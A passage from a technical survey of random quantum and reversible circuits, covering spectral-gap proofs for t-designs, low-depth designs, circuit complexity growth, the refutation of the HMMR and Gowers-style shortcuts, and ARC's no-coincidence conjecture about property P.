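Averaging over all random gates on neighbouring qubits i and i + 1 gives a projector that keeps whatever those gates leave unchanged. Πᵢ is the opposite projector, which keeps only what the averaging removes, and H is the sum of all the Πᵢ. H is zero exactly on the patterns that every gate leaves unchanged, which are the same patterns that the Haar measure leaves unchanged. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H measures how fast the most persistent of the other patterns fades. To show that this eigenvalue is at least c, one proves that H² ≥ cH, meaning that H² − cH has no negative eigenvalues.

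When one multiplies out H², each Πᵢ² is just Πᵢ, so the squares add up to H. If i and j are at least two places apart, the gates act on different qubits, and the product ΠᵢΠⱼ has no negative eigenvalues, so one can drop it. Products of neighbours can be negative, but each involves only three qubits. Let D be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Πᵢ + Πᵢ₊₁. Then (Πᵢ + Πᵢ₊₁)² ≥ D(Πᵢ + Πᵢ₊₁), and multiplying out the left side gives

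ΠᵢΠᵢ₊₁ + Πᵢ₊₁Πᵢ ≥ −(1 − D)(Πᵢ + Πᵢ₊₁).

Each Πᵢ appears in at most two of these inequalities, so adding them up along the line gives H² ≥ H − 2(1 − D)H = (2D − 1)H. If D is greater than 1/2, the calculation on three qubits therefore gives a positive lower bound, 2D − 1, on the spectral gap of H for a line of any length.

Haar-random gates do not pass this threshold. Haferkamp and Hunter-Jones had found numerical evidence that D is exactly 1/2, and *Spectral gaps and slow modes of Pauli rotations and random quantum circuits* (Dong and Fan, 2026) implies that D is at most 1/2, so the method gives no gap. Baer and Haah got around this by applying the method to two other random walks and combining the results.

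The first walk uses random two-qubit Clifford gates. There are finitely many of these, so one can calculate D exactly. After dividing out the Pauli matrices and phases, the three-qubit Clifford group has 1,451,520 elements. A matrix with a row and a column for each element would have more than two trillion entries, so Baer and Haah obtained the eigenvalues from the group's character table, in exact arithmetic on a laptop. They found D = 3/5, so 2D − 1 = 1/5. Going from a sum of projectors to gates applied in two layers reduces the lower bound on the gap by a factor of 16, so the Clifford brickwork circuit has a gap of at least 1/80.

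The other walk consists of random Pauli rotations. Each step chooses a random angle θ and one of the 4^n − 1 non-identity Pauli strings P, then applies e^(iθP). Two strings either commute or anticommute (PQ = −QP). Products of projectors for commuting strings again have no negative eigenvalues. If P and Q anticommute, then P, Q and −iPQ behave like the three axes of rotation of a single qubit, so the small calculation involves only one qubit. The sum of the three projectors has smallest nonzero eigenvalue 5/4, which is above the threshold of nearly 1 for this version of the argument. Each string belongs to 4^(n−1) such triples. Summing over the triples gives H² ≥ (1 + 4^(n−1)/4)H, and dividing by the number of strings gives a gap of more than 1/16.

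A random Pauli rotation is also the same as a random rotation of one qubit about its z axis, placed between a random Clifford unitary and its inverse. Baer and Haah first replace the inverse with an independent random Clifford unitary, then replace both Clifford unitaries with Clifford brickwork circuits of 1,024 steps. The moment operators of these circuits are close enough to those of random Clifford unitaries that the gap stays above 1/32. They then replace each Clifford gate with a Haar-random gate on the same two qubits, which cannot slow the mixing, and absorb the single rotation into one of these gates. The result is an ordinary brickwork circuit of fixed depth.

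On a line of a million qubits, 1,024 steps are enough to bring the moment operators close in operator norm, even though information cannot cross the line in that time. This is possible because closeness in operator norm is a weak condition. Turning it into a guarantee about experiments requires the factor nt in the formula for the number of steps.

The constant 2^−53 comes from losses in these conversions. Dong and Fan raised the bound for the brickwork circuit to 1/40. For 64 qubits, t = 2 and ε = 2^−40, this lowers the formula's step count from about 2 × 10^18 to about 8,200. They also found the exact gap for the Clifford brickwork circuit, 1 − (4/5)cos(π/n) for n ≥ 4, which approaches 1/5 as n grows. For random Pauli rotations, they confirmed Baer and Haah's conjectured formula for the gap, which approaches 1/8 for large n. The formula holds if one ignores the unitary's overall phase,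 as in experiments. Counting the phase makes the gap slightly smaller.

### Shallow circuits from small random blocks

A brickwork depth proportional to n looks natural, because a signal needs that long to cross the line. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang (2024) showed in *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* that designs can nevertheless have a depth proportional to log n. They divide the line into patches and apply random unitaries to blocks of two neighbouring patches. A second layer of blocks, shifted by one patch, joins the first layer together. If each block is a t-design with error ε/n and each patch has at least

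log₂(nt²/ε)

qubits, the whole circuit is a t-design with multiplicative error ε. For 1,000 qubits, t = 2 and ε = 0.01, patches of 19 qubits are enough.

To see why, consider two uses of the circuit, so t = 2. Averaging over a random block erases everything about the two copies of the input except how much they have in common. The result is a combination of two operators, one that leaves the copies alone and one that swaps them. Two overlapping blocks could have different operators, but on an overlap of b qubits the normalised inner product between the two operators is only 2^−b, or about one in 500,000 for b = 19. The operators on the two blocks therefore almost always match, as they would if the blocks were parts of one large random unitary. For general t there are t! ways to permute the copies, and joining two blocks adds an error of at most about 5t²/2^b.

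This matters in the laboratory because a device with an error rate of 0.5% per gate can run only roughly 200 gates before errors dominate. Schuster and colleagues estimate that, within this limit, one common measurement technique works on about 15 qubits with linear-depth circuits and about 40 with their circuits.

The construction leaves out some of the gates of an ordinary brickwork circuit. Putting random gates back seems unlikely to make the circuit less random, but Schuster and colleagues could not rule it out. Baer and Haah's bound is slower but applies to the ordinary circuit.

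Later work has reduced the depth further. For qubits on a line, Liu and Helsen separated the dependence on n from the dependence on t, and came within a factor of log t of the known lower bound. When gates can connect any two qubits, Cui and colleagues need a depth of only about log t · log log(nt/ε), but they use many spare qubits. Their circuits change the signs of amplitudes according to random polynomials, which are a standard way to get exact k-wise independent functions in classical computing. In *Low-Depth Random Unitaries without Ancillae* (2026), Du, Cheng and Ma avoid the spare qubits by borrowing idle ones and restoring them afterwards. They also show that a sufficiently accurate design becomes exact if one adjusts the probabilities of its circuits by at most a quarter, though finding these adjustments currently takes exponential time.

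The table omits constants, and for Schuster and colleagues and Du and colleagues it also omits logarithmic factors in t.

| Result | Connections | Depth | Spare qubits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and Haah | line, ordinary brickwork | nt + log(1/ε) | none | multiplicative |
| Schuster and colleagues | line | t·log(n/ε) | none | multiplicative |
| Liu and Helsen | line, t up to order n | log(n/ε) + t·log t | none | multiplicative |
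| Du and colleagues | any two qubits | t·log log(n/ε) | none | multiplicative |
| Cui and colleagues | any two qubits | log t·log log(nt/ε) | about nt | measurable |

### Why permutations cannot do the same

The light cone of an input wire is the set of output wires that it can affect. In a classical circuit, flipping one input bit and comparing the two outputs reveals the cone, because no bit outside it changes. Classical circuits on a line therefore need depth proportional to n, and gluing blocks together cannot avoid this. If two blocks overlap only in the middle of the line and the right block acts first, a change at the far left never reaches the far right. Even if gates can join any three wires, each layer at most triples the light cone, so the depth must grow at least as fast as log n. The quantum designs of Du and colleagues need only depth of order log log n for fixed t and ε.

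The same experiment on a shallow quantum circuit also leaves the distant qubits in the same state in both runs. However, measuring the same quantum state twice usually gives two different random strings, so the experimenter can't tell from the results that the states were equal. Schuster and colleagues explain that the circuit scrambles information about its input into many quantities that can't all be measured together, and almost none of them are compatible with the measurement the experimenter chooses.

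An experimenter who can run the circuit backwards gets around this by running it forwards, flipping one qubit, and running it in reverse. If the circuit is shallow, every qubit outside a small region returns to its starting value. Designs that withstand such tests need light cones that cover the whole system, which requires a depth of at least order log n even when gates can connect any two qubits. Parella-Dilmé and colleagues reached this limit for fixed t and fixed measurable error. Their construction uses no spare qubits, and its key component pairs the qubits at random in each layer.

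Grevink, Haferkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Will it glue?*, proved that gluing fails for several restricted families of quantum circuits, including circuits whose matrices contain only real numbers and, for t of at least 4, Clifford circuits. In the real case, an entangled state of two copies of the system stays the same whenever the same real unitary acts on both. An experimenter can disturb one qubit of this state, apply the circuit to both copies and check the distant qubits. After a shallow circuit, they are still in their original entangled state. Permutation matrices are also real, so this test detects shallow classical circuits too. With complex entries, the entangled state no longer stays fixed, so the test fails.

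### Complexity grows with the number of gates

The shallow designs show that a circuit can pass a test with few uses without being complicated. Circuit complexity is a separate measure, the smallest number of two-qubit gates needed to compute a unitary to within a fixed error δ. In 2018 Brown and Susskind, motivated by black hole physics, conjectured that the complexity of a random quantum circuit grows in proportion to its number of gates for an exponentially long time. Earlier proofs covered only exact computation of the unitary, or gave a much slower rate of growth. Chen and colleagues proved the conjecture for constant error, showing that a random circuit of L gates has complexity at least of order L/n⁴, as long as L is at most of order 2^(n/2).

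Baer and Haah improved both the bound and its range. Their proof, which follows the same argument, begins with one fixed unitary V. If a random circuit is a t-design, the probability that it lands within δ of V is at most about

t! / (4^(nt) · (1 − δ²)^t).

The next step is to count the possible short circuits. Two-qubit gates vary continuously, so there are infinitely many circuits of R gates, but a finite grid comes close to all of them. Each gate has 16 real parameters, so the logarithm of the number of grid points is of order R·log(nR). Unless this is at least of order nt, the random circuit will almost certainly miss every point on the grid. With L gates on random pairs of qubits, one gets a t-design for t of order L/n². Putting this together, a random circuit of L gates almost certainly has complexity at least of order

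L / (n·log(nL)).

This holds for L up to 4^((1−γ)n), where γ is any fixed number between 0 and 1.

Li (2026), in *One Gate at a Time*, removed the factor of n. The new bound is of order L/log L for every L from 2 to 4^n, by which point the complexity is close to its maximum. Since the circuit has L gates, the bound is too low by at most a constant times log L. For 128 qubits and 16,384 gates, the earlier expression, L/(n·ln(nL)), is about 9 and the new one, L/ln L, is about 1,700, but each bound also has an unknown constant factor.

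Li's argument does not use designs. Changing one gate slightly moves the final unitary in some direction, and there are 4^n − 1 independent directions. As long as L is well below that number, the directions for different gates mostly don't line up, so each new gate spreads the possible results in a new direction. The chance of getting a result near any particular unitary then becomes extremely small. The argument also shows almost linear complexity growth for a walk on real matrices whose spectral gap is only about 2^−n, so complexity can grow without rapid mixing.

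This method depends on changing gates continuously. Classical gates cannot be changed that way, so the method does not carry over directly to random reversible circuits. Chen and colleagues' bound of L/(n³ log n) gives the same qualitative answer for those circuits.

This means we can't summarize a typical random circuit with a much shorter circuit that computes the same function, because there isn't one. Changing the language of the summary doesn't help much either. Li's estimate applies to any list of candidate unitaries fixed in advance, provided that the logarithm of its length is at most a small constant times L. So if we choose a description language before drawing the circuit, and L is large enough compared with n, then almost certainly no description much shorter than L bits, whether written in gates, formulas or anything else, will match the circuit's unitary.

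These results concern typical circuits and complete descriptions of what they compute. A circuit made of cancelling pairs has a very short equivalent, but such circuits are too rare to affect the bounds. A single fact about a typical circuit, such as how often one output bit equals one input bit, may have a short explanation. ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the description of the computation, so an incompressible circuit can still have an explanation in ARC's sense.

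## Passing every efficient test: the Gowers conjecture and the failure of a shortcut

Approximate k-wise independence protects against attackers who make at most k queries. Encryption has to withstand any polynomial number of queries, so cryptographers ask for a pseudorandom permutation. This is an ensemble of permutations that one can sample and run in polynomial time. Every polynomial-time distinguisher with query access must have only a negligible advantage in telling it from a uniformly random permutation. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/n^c for all large enough n.

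Neither guarantee implies the other. If pseudorandom permutations exist, some can be chosen using only √n random bits. Each input then has at most 2^√n possible outputs out of 2^n, so the ensemble is not even approximately 1-wise independent, but no efficient attacker can detect this. Conversely, random affine maps are exactly 3-wise independent, but an attacker can distinguish them from truly random permutations with a few queries.

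A stronger version of the definition also lets the distinguisher query the inverse. To see the difference, take a pseudorandom permutation and swap two of its outputs so that the strings it sends to 00…00 and 00…01 differ only in their last bit. Someone limited to forward queries would have to hit one of these two strings by luck, but someone who can query the inverse at 00…00 and 00…01 would immediately see that the results differ only in their last bit.

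### The Gowers conjecture

According to the Gowers conjecture, random reversible circuits of large enough polynomial depth in n are pseudorandom permutations. Gowers set it out in a 2013 blog post, "How not to prove that P is not equal to NP". ARC uses a more specific version, in which a depth of Õ(n) is enough.

A proof of the Gowers conjecture would also prove that P is not equal to NP. With unlimited computing power, one can distinguish a polynomial-size circuit from a random permutation by searching for a short gate list that matches the outputs on enough fixed inputs. This search is an NP problem, since a proposed gate list is easy to check. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could do the search and distinguish the two, contradicting the conjecture.

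By the same reasoning, the map from a gate list to its outputs on those inputs is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Most of classical cryptography requires that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

The evidence for the conjecture is therefore indirect. The mixing theorems rule out differential, linear and other attacks that need only a few queries, and nobody has published an efficient attack on deep circuits of uniformly random gates. He and O'Donnell also show how to build a pseudorandom permutation from reversible gates that each act on a small part of the input, provided that pseudorandom functions exist (these are like pseudorandom permutations but need not be invertible). Local gates are therefore no obstacle in themselves, but this construction chooses its gates by design, while the conjecture is about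 gates chosen at random. Some cryptographers already build on the conjecture, including Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, whose proposal for obfuscation depends on an assumption that extends it.

### Pseudorandom unitaries

A pseudorandom unitary is an efficient ensemble of quantum circuits that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can distinguish from a Haar-random unitary with more than negligible advantage. The algorithm can query the circuit any polynomial number of times, entangle its inputs with a memory and let each query depend on earlier results. As with permutations, the strong version also allows queries to the inverse. The definition of a t-design instead limits the algorithm to t queries but does not limit its computing power.

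The quantum Gowers conjecture, which is also open, says that deep random quantum circuits are pseudorandom unitaries. A proof of it might not settle P versus NP. The argument above does not apply because a query to a quantum circuit returns a quantum state, which the experimenter cannot simply copy into a table and compare with candidate gate lists. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba cite a 2021 result by Kretschmer as strong evidence that pseudorandom unitaries can exist even without one-way functions. The conjecture could plausibly hold even if quantum computers could solve every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP.

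Designed ensembles have proofs of pseudorandomness that assume only that some one-way function resists quantum computers. Metger, Poremba, Sinha and Yuen (2024) applied a random Clifford unitary, then flipped the signs of amplitudes with a pseudorandom function, then applied a pseudorandom permutation, and proved the result secure against experimenters who make all their queries in parallel. Ma and Huang (2025) extended the proof to adaptive queries and gave a variant that also withstands inverse queries. *Quantum Lazy Sampling and Path Recording for Any Group* (2026) proves that the sign flips are unnecessary against forward queries. Any unitary 2-design on n qubits followed by a uniformly random permutation is within a constant times t²/2^n of a Haar-random unitary for t uses. For 128 qubits and a trillion uses, t²/2^n is about 3 × 10^−15.

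This links the two Gowers conjectures. If random reversible circuits are pseudorandom even to a quantum computer that can query them in superposition, then a random Clifford circuit followed by a random reversible circuit is a pseudorandom unitary. This does not imply that a circuit of Haar-random two-qubit gates is a pseudorandom unitary.

### Why four looked like enough

Researchers can prove k-wise independence, but a proof of pseudorandomness would also prove that P is not equal to NP. In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff proposed the HMMR conjecture, which connects the two properties. It applies to computations made of polynomially many rounds, drawn independently from one distribution, where each output bit of a round depends on at most a constant number of that round's input bits. Under the conjecture, if the whole computation is approximately 4-wise independent, with an error that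 Gay and colleagues put at exp(−n), then it is a pseudorandom permutation.

Gay and colleagues noted that if the conjecture had been true, their theorem about wires in a square grid, with k = 4, would have implied that circuits of depth about √n give pseudorandom permutations. The conjecture would also have given designers of block ciphers a simple target. It would still have been hard to prove, because together with the mixing theorems it implies that P is not equal to NP.

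The number four comes from group theory. Composing affine maps always gives another affine map. But for permutations of 25 or more objects, only two collections closed under composition can carry any four objects to any other four: the set of all permutations and the set of all even ones. A set of gates that passes this test at four must therefore eventually generate at least every even permutation, which leaves no structure for an attacker to use. This argument is weak because generating all even permutations takes exponentially many gates, and a pseudorandom permutation has only polynomially many.

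The requirement that rounds be local was meant to exclude artificial examples. Without it, one could take a 4-wise independent family built on intricate algebra and attack the algebra.

### An affine circuit unmasked

The affine case shows that a failure at k = 4 can be complete. One example is a circuit on four wires, a, b, c and d, with four gates: a CNOT that flips b when a is 1, a NOT on c, a CNOT that flips d when b is 1, and a CNOT that flips a when d is 1. Someone who doesn't know the gates makes five queries.

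| Input abcd | Output | Change from the first output |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0010 | none |
| 1000 | 0111 | 0101 |
| 0100 | 1111 | 1101 |
| 0010 | 0000 | 0010 |
| 0001 | 1011 | 1001 |

In an affine circuit, flipping an input bit always changes the same output bits, whatever the other inputs are. To predict the output for 1101, we start from 0010, the output for 0000, and XOR in the changes for a, b and d, which gives 0010 ⊕ 0101 ⊕ 1101 ⊕ 1001 = 0011. Running the gates gives the same answer. With a uniformly random permutation, the prediction would be right at most one time in 11, since 11 outputs are still unused. For an affine circuit on 128 wires, 129 queries determine the entire map however many gates there are, and one more query tests it.

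Clifford circuits play the same role in the quantum case. They form an exact 3-design, and no finite group of unitaries is an exact 4-design in dimension 3 or more. Efficient tests can distinguish their output states from Haar-random states because the outputs have stabilizers, which are Pauli strings that leave a state unchanged up to sign. When all n qubits start as 0, applying Z to any one of them changes nothing, so the initial state has n independent stabilizers. A Clifford unitary turns each of these into a stabilizer of the output state. For example, the two-qubit state with amplitude 1/√2 on both 00 and 11 has the stabilizers XX, which exchanges the two terms, and ZZ, which changes the sign of 11 twice. A Haar-random state almost certainly has no stabilizer except the identity.

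### Structure that outlasts the four-query test

A small modification hides an affine circuit from four-query tests without making it hard to recognise. One example has 128 wires and 100 Toffoli gates, with a uniformly random invertible affine map, built from CNOT and NOT gates, before, between and after the Toffoli gates. Any four inputs that XOR to zero have the form x, x ⊕ u, x ⊕ v and x ⊕ u ⊕ v. When four such strings reach a Toffoli gate with controls a and b, the gate ANDs the two control bits of each string, and the XOR of the four results is uₐv_b ⊕ u_bvₐ. This equals 1 for 6 of the 16 settings of those four bits, so each Toffoli gate breaks the relation with probability about 3/8. Once the relation is broken, the next affine map sends the four strings to an almost uniformly random list. The relation holds through all 100 gates with probability (5/8)^100, or about 4 × 10^−21, and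 no four-query test can do noticeably better.

Linear algebra can still distinguish a circuit with 100 Toffoli gates from a random permutation. Each Toffoli gate either does nothing or flips one bit, and the affine maps that follow turn that flip into a string that is the same for every input. The output is therefore an affine function of the input, XORed with some selection of 100 fixed strings. If we query all 128 settings of the last seven bits, with every other bit at 0, each output is an XOR of strings from a fixed set of at most 108: one for the constant part, seven for the free bits and 100 for the Toffoli gates. At most 108 of the outputs can therefore be linearly independent, whereas 128 outputs of a random permutation almost certainly include at least 120 that are.

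This attack works only if the number of Toffoli gates stays a little below n, so the four-query error cannot fall much below (5/8)^n. That is exponentially small but larger than exp(−n), so the example does not refute the HMMR conjecture as Gay and colleagues state it.

In *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) refuted the Gowers conjecture in full. They constructed an explicit local random permutation which, when composed with independent copies of itself, gives a 4-wise independent ensemble that is not pseudorandom. Their counterexample extends to k-wise independence for every constant k, so replacing four with a larger constant would not have saved the conjecture. The construction uses a counter, and each round may act on all the wires at once.

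The result, which appeared at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT in 2026, also matters for practical ciphers. Over the past two decades, several analyses of block ciphers have proved approximate k-wise independence and treated it as a sign of wider security. These proofs still rule out the attacks they cover, but cryptographers can no longer use the HMMR conjecture to infer wider security from them.

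### A Clifford circuit with rare rotations

In October 2026 Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba refuted the quantum version of the conjecture, which says that if polynomially many random local gates form an approximate 4-design with negligible error, they form a pseudorandom unitary. Each step in their refutation acts on only one or two qubits, a stricter locality condition than in the classical refutation.

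The circuit has n qubits in a ring. Each step usually applies a random Clifford gate to a random pair of neighbouring qubits. With probability 1/m, where m is a constant times n², the step instead rotates the first qubit about its z axis by a random angle, which is almost never a Clifford operation. The walk takes 3m⌈log² n⌉ steps, so about 3·log² n of them are rotations.

To see why so few rotations are enough, count the patterns that survive averaging, since these are what the t-th moment operator leaves unchanged. The Haar measure leaves t! independent patterns, one for each way of permuting the t copies. For large n, the Clifford group leaves

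(2^0 + 1)(2^1 + 1)⋯(2^(t−2) + 1).

At t = 3 both numbers are 6, which is why Clifford circuits are a 3-design. At t = 4 they are 24 and 30. The Clifford gates quickly suppress everything outside these 30 patterns, so the rotations have to remove only the six extra ones, however many qubits there are. Each stretch of m steps contains about one rotation and shrinks the extra patterns by a constant factor, so after 3·log² n stretches they are smaller than any inverse polynomial in n. For larger fixed t there are more extra patterns, but their number still doesn't depend on n.

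The usual conversion from a spectral gap to a guarantee about experiments multiplies the error by a factor exponential in n, and a walk long enough to compensate would contain too many rotations. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba therefore treat the two kinds of pattern separately. The Clifford gates shrink most patterns so much within a single stretch that the exponential factor doesn't matter. The remaining few contribute a sum of a fixed number of decaying exponentials to the result of any experiment. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the first few values of this sum are limited, and a lemma then shows that all later values must decay. The final guarantee covers adaptive experiments with t uses.

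The distinguisher runs the circuit on the all-zero state and tests for surviving stabilizers. A rotation of one qubit about its z axis preserves every stabilizer that commutes with Z on that qubit, so each rotation removes at most one independent stabilizer. The Toffoli gates above are the classical counterpart, since each adds only one fixed string. With 1,024 qubits and base-2 logarithms, the circuit has about 300 rotations on average and almost never more than 600, so at least 424 of the original 1,024 stabilizers almost always remain.

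The test, from earlier work by Bittel and Leone, measures copies of the output state in groups of four. Each group yields a Pauli string that commutes with all the surviving stabilizers. The test then uses linear algebra to find the strings in the span of these samples that commute with every sample. It picks one of them at random, measures it on two fresh copies and outputs "yes" if the results agree. If it finds no such string, it outputs "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Overall, the probability of a "yes" is at least about 5/8 for the circuit and at most about 1/2 for a Haar-random unitary. One run needs 12h + 10 copies when there are at most h rotations, or 7,210 copies for h = 600. In general, the number of queries grows as log² n.

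### Matching a polynomial number of moments

Both refutations concern a constant number of queries or uses, which leaves open whether a number that grows with n would be enough. It isn't enough for ensembles with no locality condition. For any t that is polynomial in n, Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba describe a second ensemble that passes every experiment with t uses, but that an efficient algorithm detects with a number of queries proportional to nt.

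The circuit has two parts. The first, B, scrambles the state space almost completely but leaves unchanged the one state in which all 2^n strings have equal amplitude. The second, F, multiplies the amplitude of each string x by 1 or −1 according to the bit f(x), where f comes from a family of polynomials over a finite field. Choosing f takes a seed of 2nt random bits, and the values of f on any 2t strings are independent fair coin tosses.

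B leaves the equal-amplitude state unchanged, so an experimenter who feeds it in gets back a state whose signs give the values of f. With only t copies, the signs look completely random. But a simple measurement on one copy produces a random pair of strings x and y together with f(x) ⊕ f(y), which gives a linear equation in the bits of the seed. With enough equations, the experimenter can recover f by Gaussian elimination and check it against fresh copies.

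For 64 qubits and t = 1,000, any experiment with 1,000 uses has an advantage of at most about 10^−13, plus an error from B that can be made arbitrarily small. The seed has 128,000 bits. A wrong seed, meaning one that gives a different state, satisfies each equation with probability at most 5/8, so about 189,000 equations almost certainly eliminate every wrong seed among the 2^128,000 possibilities. An ensemble can therefore pass every test with 1,000 uses but almost certainly fail one with fewer than 200,000.

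This also affects physics, where researchers use designs to model how black holes and other many-body systems scramble information. A design reaches maximal scrambling once t is proportional to n. This means that if the circuit's inputs and outputs are each split in half, every standard measure of the entanglement between one input half plus one output half and the remaining halves is close to its maximum. The second ensemble can reach this regime, with an average min-entropy (the strictest of these measures) within 8 bits of its maximum of n. A quantum computer can still identify the ensemble with on the order of n² queries.

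### A new threshold

Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba propose a replacement for the HMMR conjecture that combines the two conditions. They conjecture that a circuit of polynomially many independent local gates, all drawn from the same distribution, is a pseudorandom unitary if it forms an approximate t-design with t proportional to n and negligible error. Neither of their counterexamples applies, because the Clifford walk matches only a constant number of moments and the second ensemble depends on a separate circuit for F that no local random walk would produce. Ordinary random quantum circuits are known to reach this design order at polynomial depth, so a proof of the new conjecture would also prove the quantum Gowers conjecture.

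The near-affine circuits give some support to a threshold of this size in the classical case. The attack with seven free bits uses 128 queries on 128 wires. More generally, such an attack on a circuit with h Toffoli gates needs only slightly more than h queries when h is comfortably below n. A classical ensemble that is k-wise independent with small error, for k somewhat above n, therefore cannot consist of near-affine circuits. This rules out one kind of structure, but others may remain possible. After the failure at four, the absence of known counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2004.

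None of these counterexamples applies directly to circuits of uniformly random gates. They work because the circuits contain few gates outside an orderly set, such as the affine or Clifford gates, or because the circuits are built to include a state that the scrambling leaves unchanged. Only one in 30 of the reversible three-bit gates is affine, so a random circuit with 16,384 gates contains about 15,800 non-affine gates, whereas the linear-algebra attack on 128 wires fails at around 120 Toffoli gates. Haar-random two-qubit gates are Clifford with probability zero. Both Gowers conjectures remain open, but the shortcut that might have led to proofs of them is no longer available.

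Moment tests are a poor way to certify that an ensemble has no structure. A near-affine circuit with 100 Toffoli gates passes every four-query test, yet a simple description still accounts for much of its behaviour. Such a circuit could serve as a planted test instance, with an adjustable number of Toffoli gates to control its difficulty, but only for methods limited to querying it. A method that can read the gate list could identify the circuit by counting Toffoli gates, without finding the relations between its outputs.

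## The conjecture that every outrageous coincidence in a circuit can be explained

Counting Toffoli gates identifies a near-affine circuit, but circuits can be unusual in many other ways. ARC conjectures that, for one extremely improbable property, a single efficient algorithm can recognise why any given circuit has it, if given a hint about where to look. The conjecture formalises a principle that Timothy Gowers proposed for all of mathematics.

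### Coincidences in mathematics

Gowers (2023) asked in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* why mathematicians are confident in statements that nobody has proved. Most believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Yet nobody can even rule out that all the digits from some point on are 0 or 1.

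His answer is the no-coincidence principle, which is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If π had only finitely many 7s, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits known when he wrote show no bias. On this view, believing that π is normal means believing that there is no reason for a bias.

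Small coincidences need no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime. Only about 7% of numbers of that size are prime, but events with a 7% chance happen all the time. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, within a million millionth of a whole number. This coincidence does have a reason: number theorists can write the number as a series that starts with 640320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

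The principle applies only to statements that are natural enough. Without this restriction, one could invent a statement to fit any evidence. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. All the calculations that support it also fit the claim that the only exceptions are the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. A circuit of several thousand randomly chosen gates is hardly a natural object, so ARC needed another way to decide which coincidences should have an explanation.

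### Reasons that are not proofs

A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two kinds are equally common in the long run, but in a running count the 3s are usually ahead, and the 1s don't take the lead until 26,861. This happens because the count that splits evenly includes the squares of primes, at half weight, as well as the primes. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so there must be slightly more 3s among the primes themselves to balance the count.

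When ARC gave this example, the only known proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved part of that assumption, the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among remainders. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records the computer checks that confirmed the proof. This settles Chebyshev's 1853 version of the bias, a weighted sum over all primes, because Hardy, Littlewood and Landau had shown that version to be equivalent to the hypothesis for remainders modulo 4.

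No one has proved how often the 3s are ahead. In 1994 Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that they lead about 99.6% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. The calculation assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis and that the heights of the L-function's zeros are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them with nonzero whole-number coefficients adds up to zero. The new theorems don't cover this second assumption. A proof can also be much longer than a reason. The reason for the bias fits in two sentences, but the new proof of just one ingredient first took about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and a shortened version still takes about 76,000.

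Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to formalize such reasoning as a theory of "heuristic arguments". Its main principle is the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, and so infinitely many such pairs. We revise this estimate when someone points out a connection. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The presumption of independence fails completely for x and x + 1, since one of them is always even.

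Sometimes the connection is much harder to see. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts that positive whole-number solutions almost certainly exist. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. A more careful analysis that uses this identity shows that no positive whole-number solutions exist.

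The simplest version of the method treats the inputs to every gate in a circuit as independent. In a three-input example from Christiano and colleagues, two gates each seem to output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. The method therefore estimates the probability that the circuit outputs 1 as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because the two gates share an input.

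The aim is a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The guess for a sum should equal the sum of the guesses for its terms. The guess should be consistent with any proof among the arguments, and repeated or irrelevant arguments should not change it. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all their conditions. Even a good estimator's guess would sometimes become less accurate when it was given a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1.

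### Property P

ARC's conjecture concerns only whether a circuit has a single property, P. A reversible circuit on 3n wires has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With three wires (n = 1), this means the last bit becomes 1 whenever it starts as 0. Since a reversible circuit is a permutation, the last bit must then also become 0 whenever it starts as 1. Of the 40,320 permutations of the three-bit strings, 576 have property P, or one in 70.

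For larger n, ARC estimates the probability by treating the circuit as a uniformly random permutation. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and the output for each one ends in n zeros with probability 2^−n. On average, this happens for 2^n of them, or 1,024 when n = 10. Property P requires that it never happens. If the events were independent, the probability of P would be

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

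This follows because, with m = 2^n, the left side is ((1 − 1/m)^m)^m, and (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e. The events are not quite independent, because two inputs can't have the same output, but an exact count lowers the probability only by a further factor of about e. For n = 10, the probability is roughly 10^−445.

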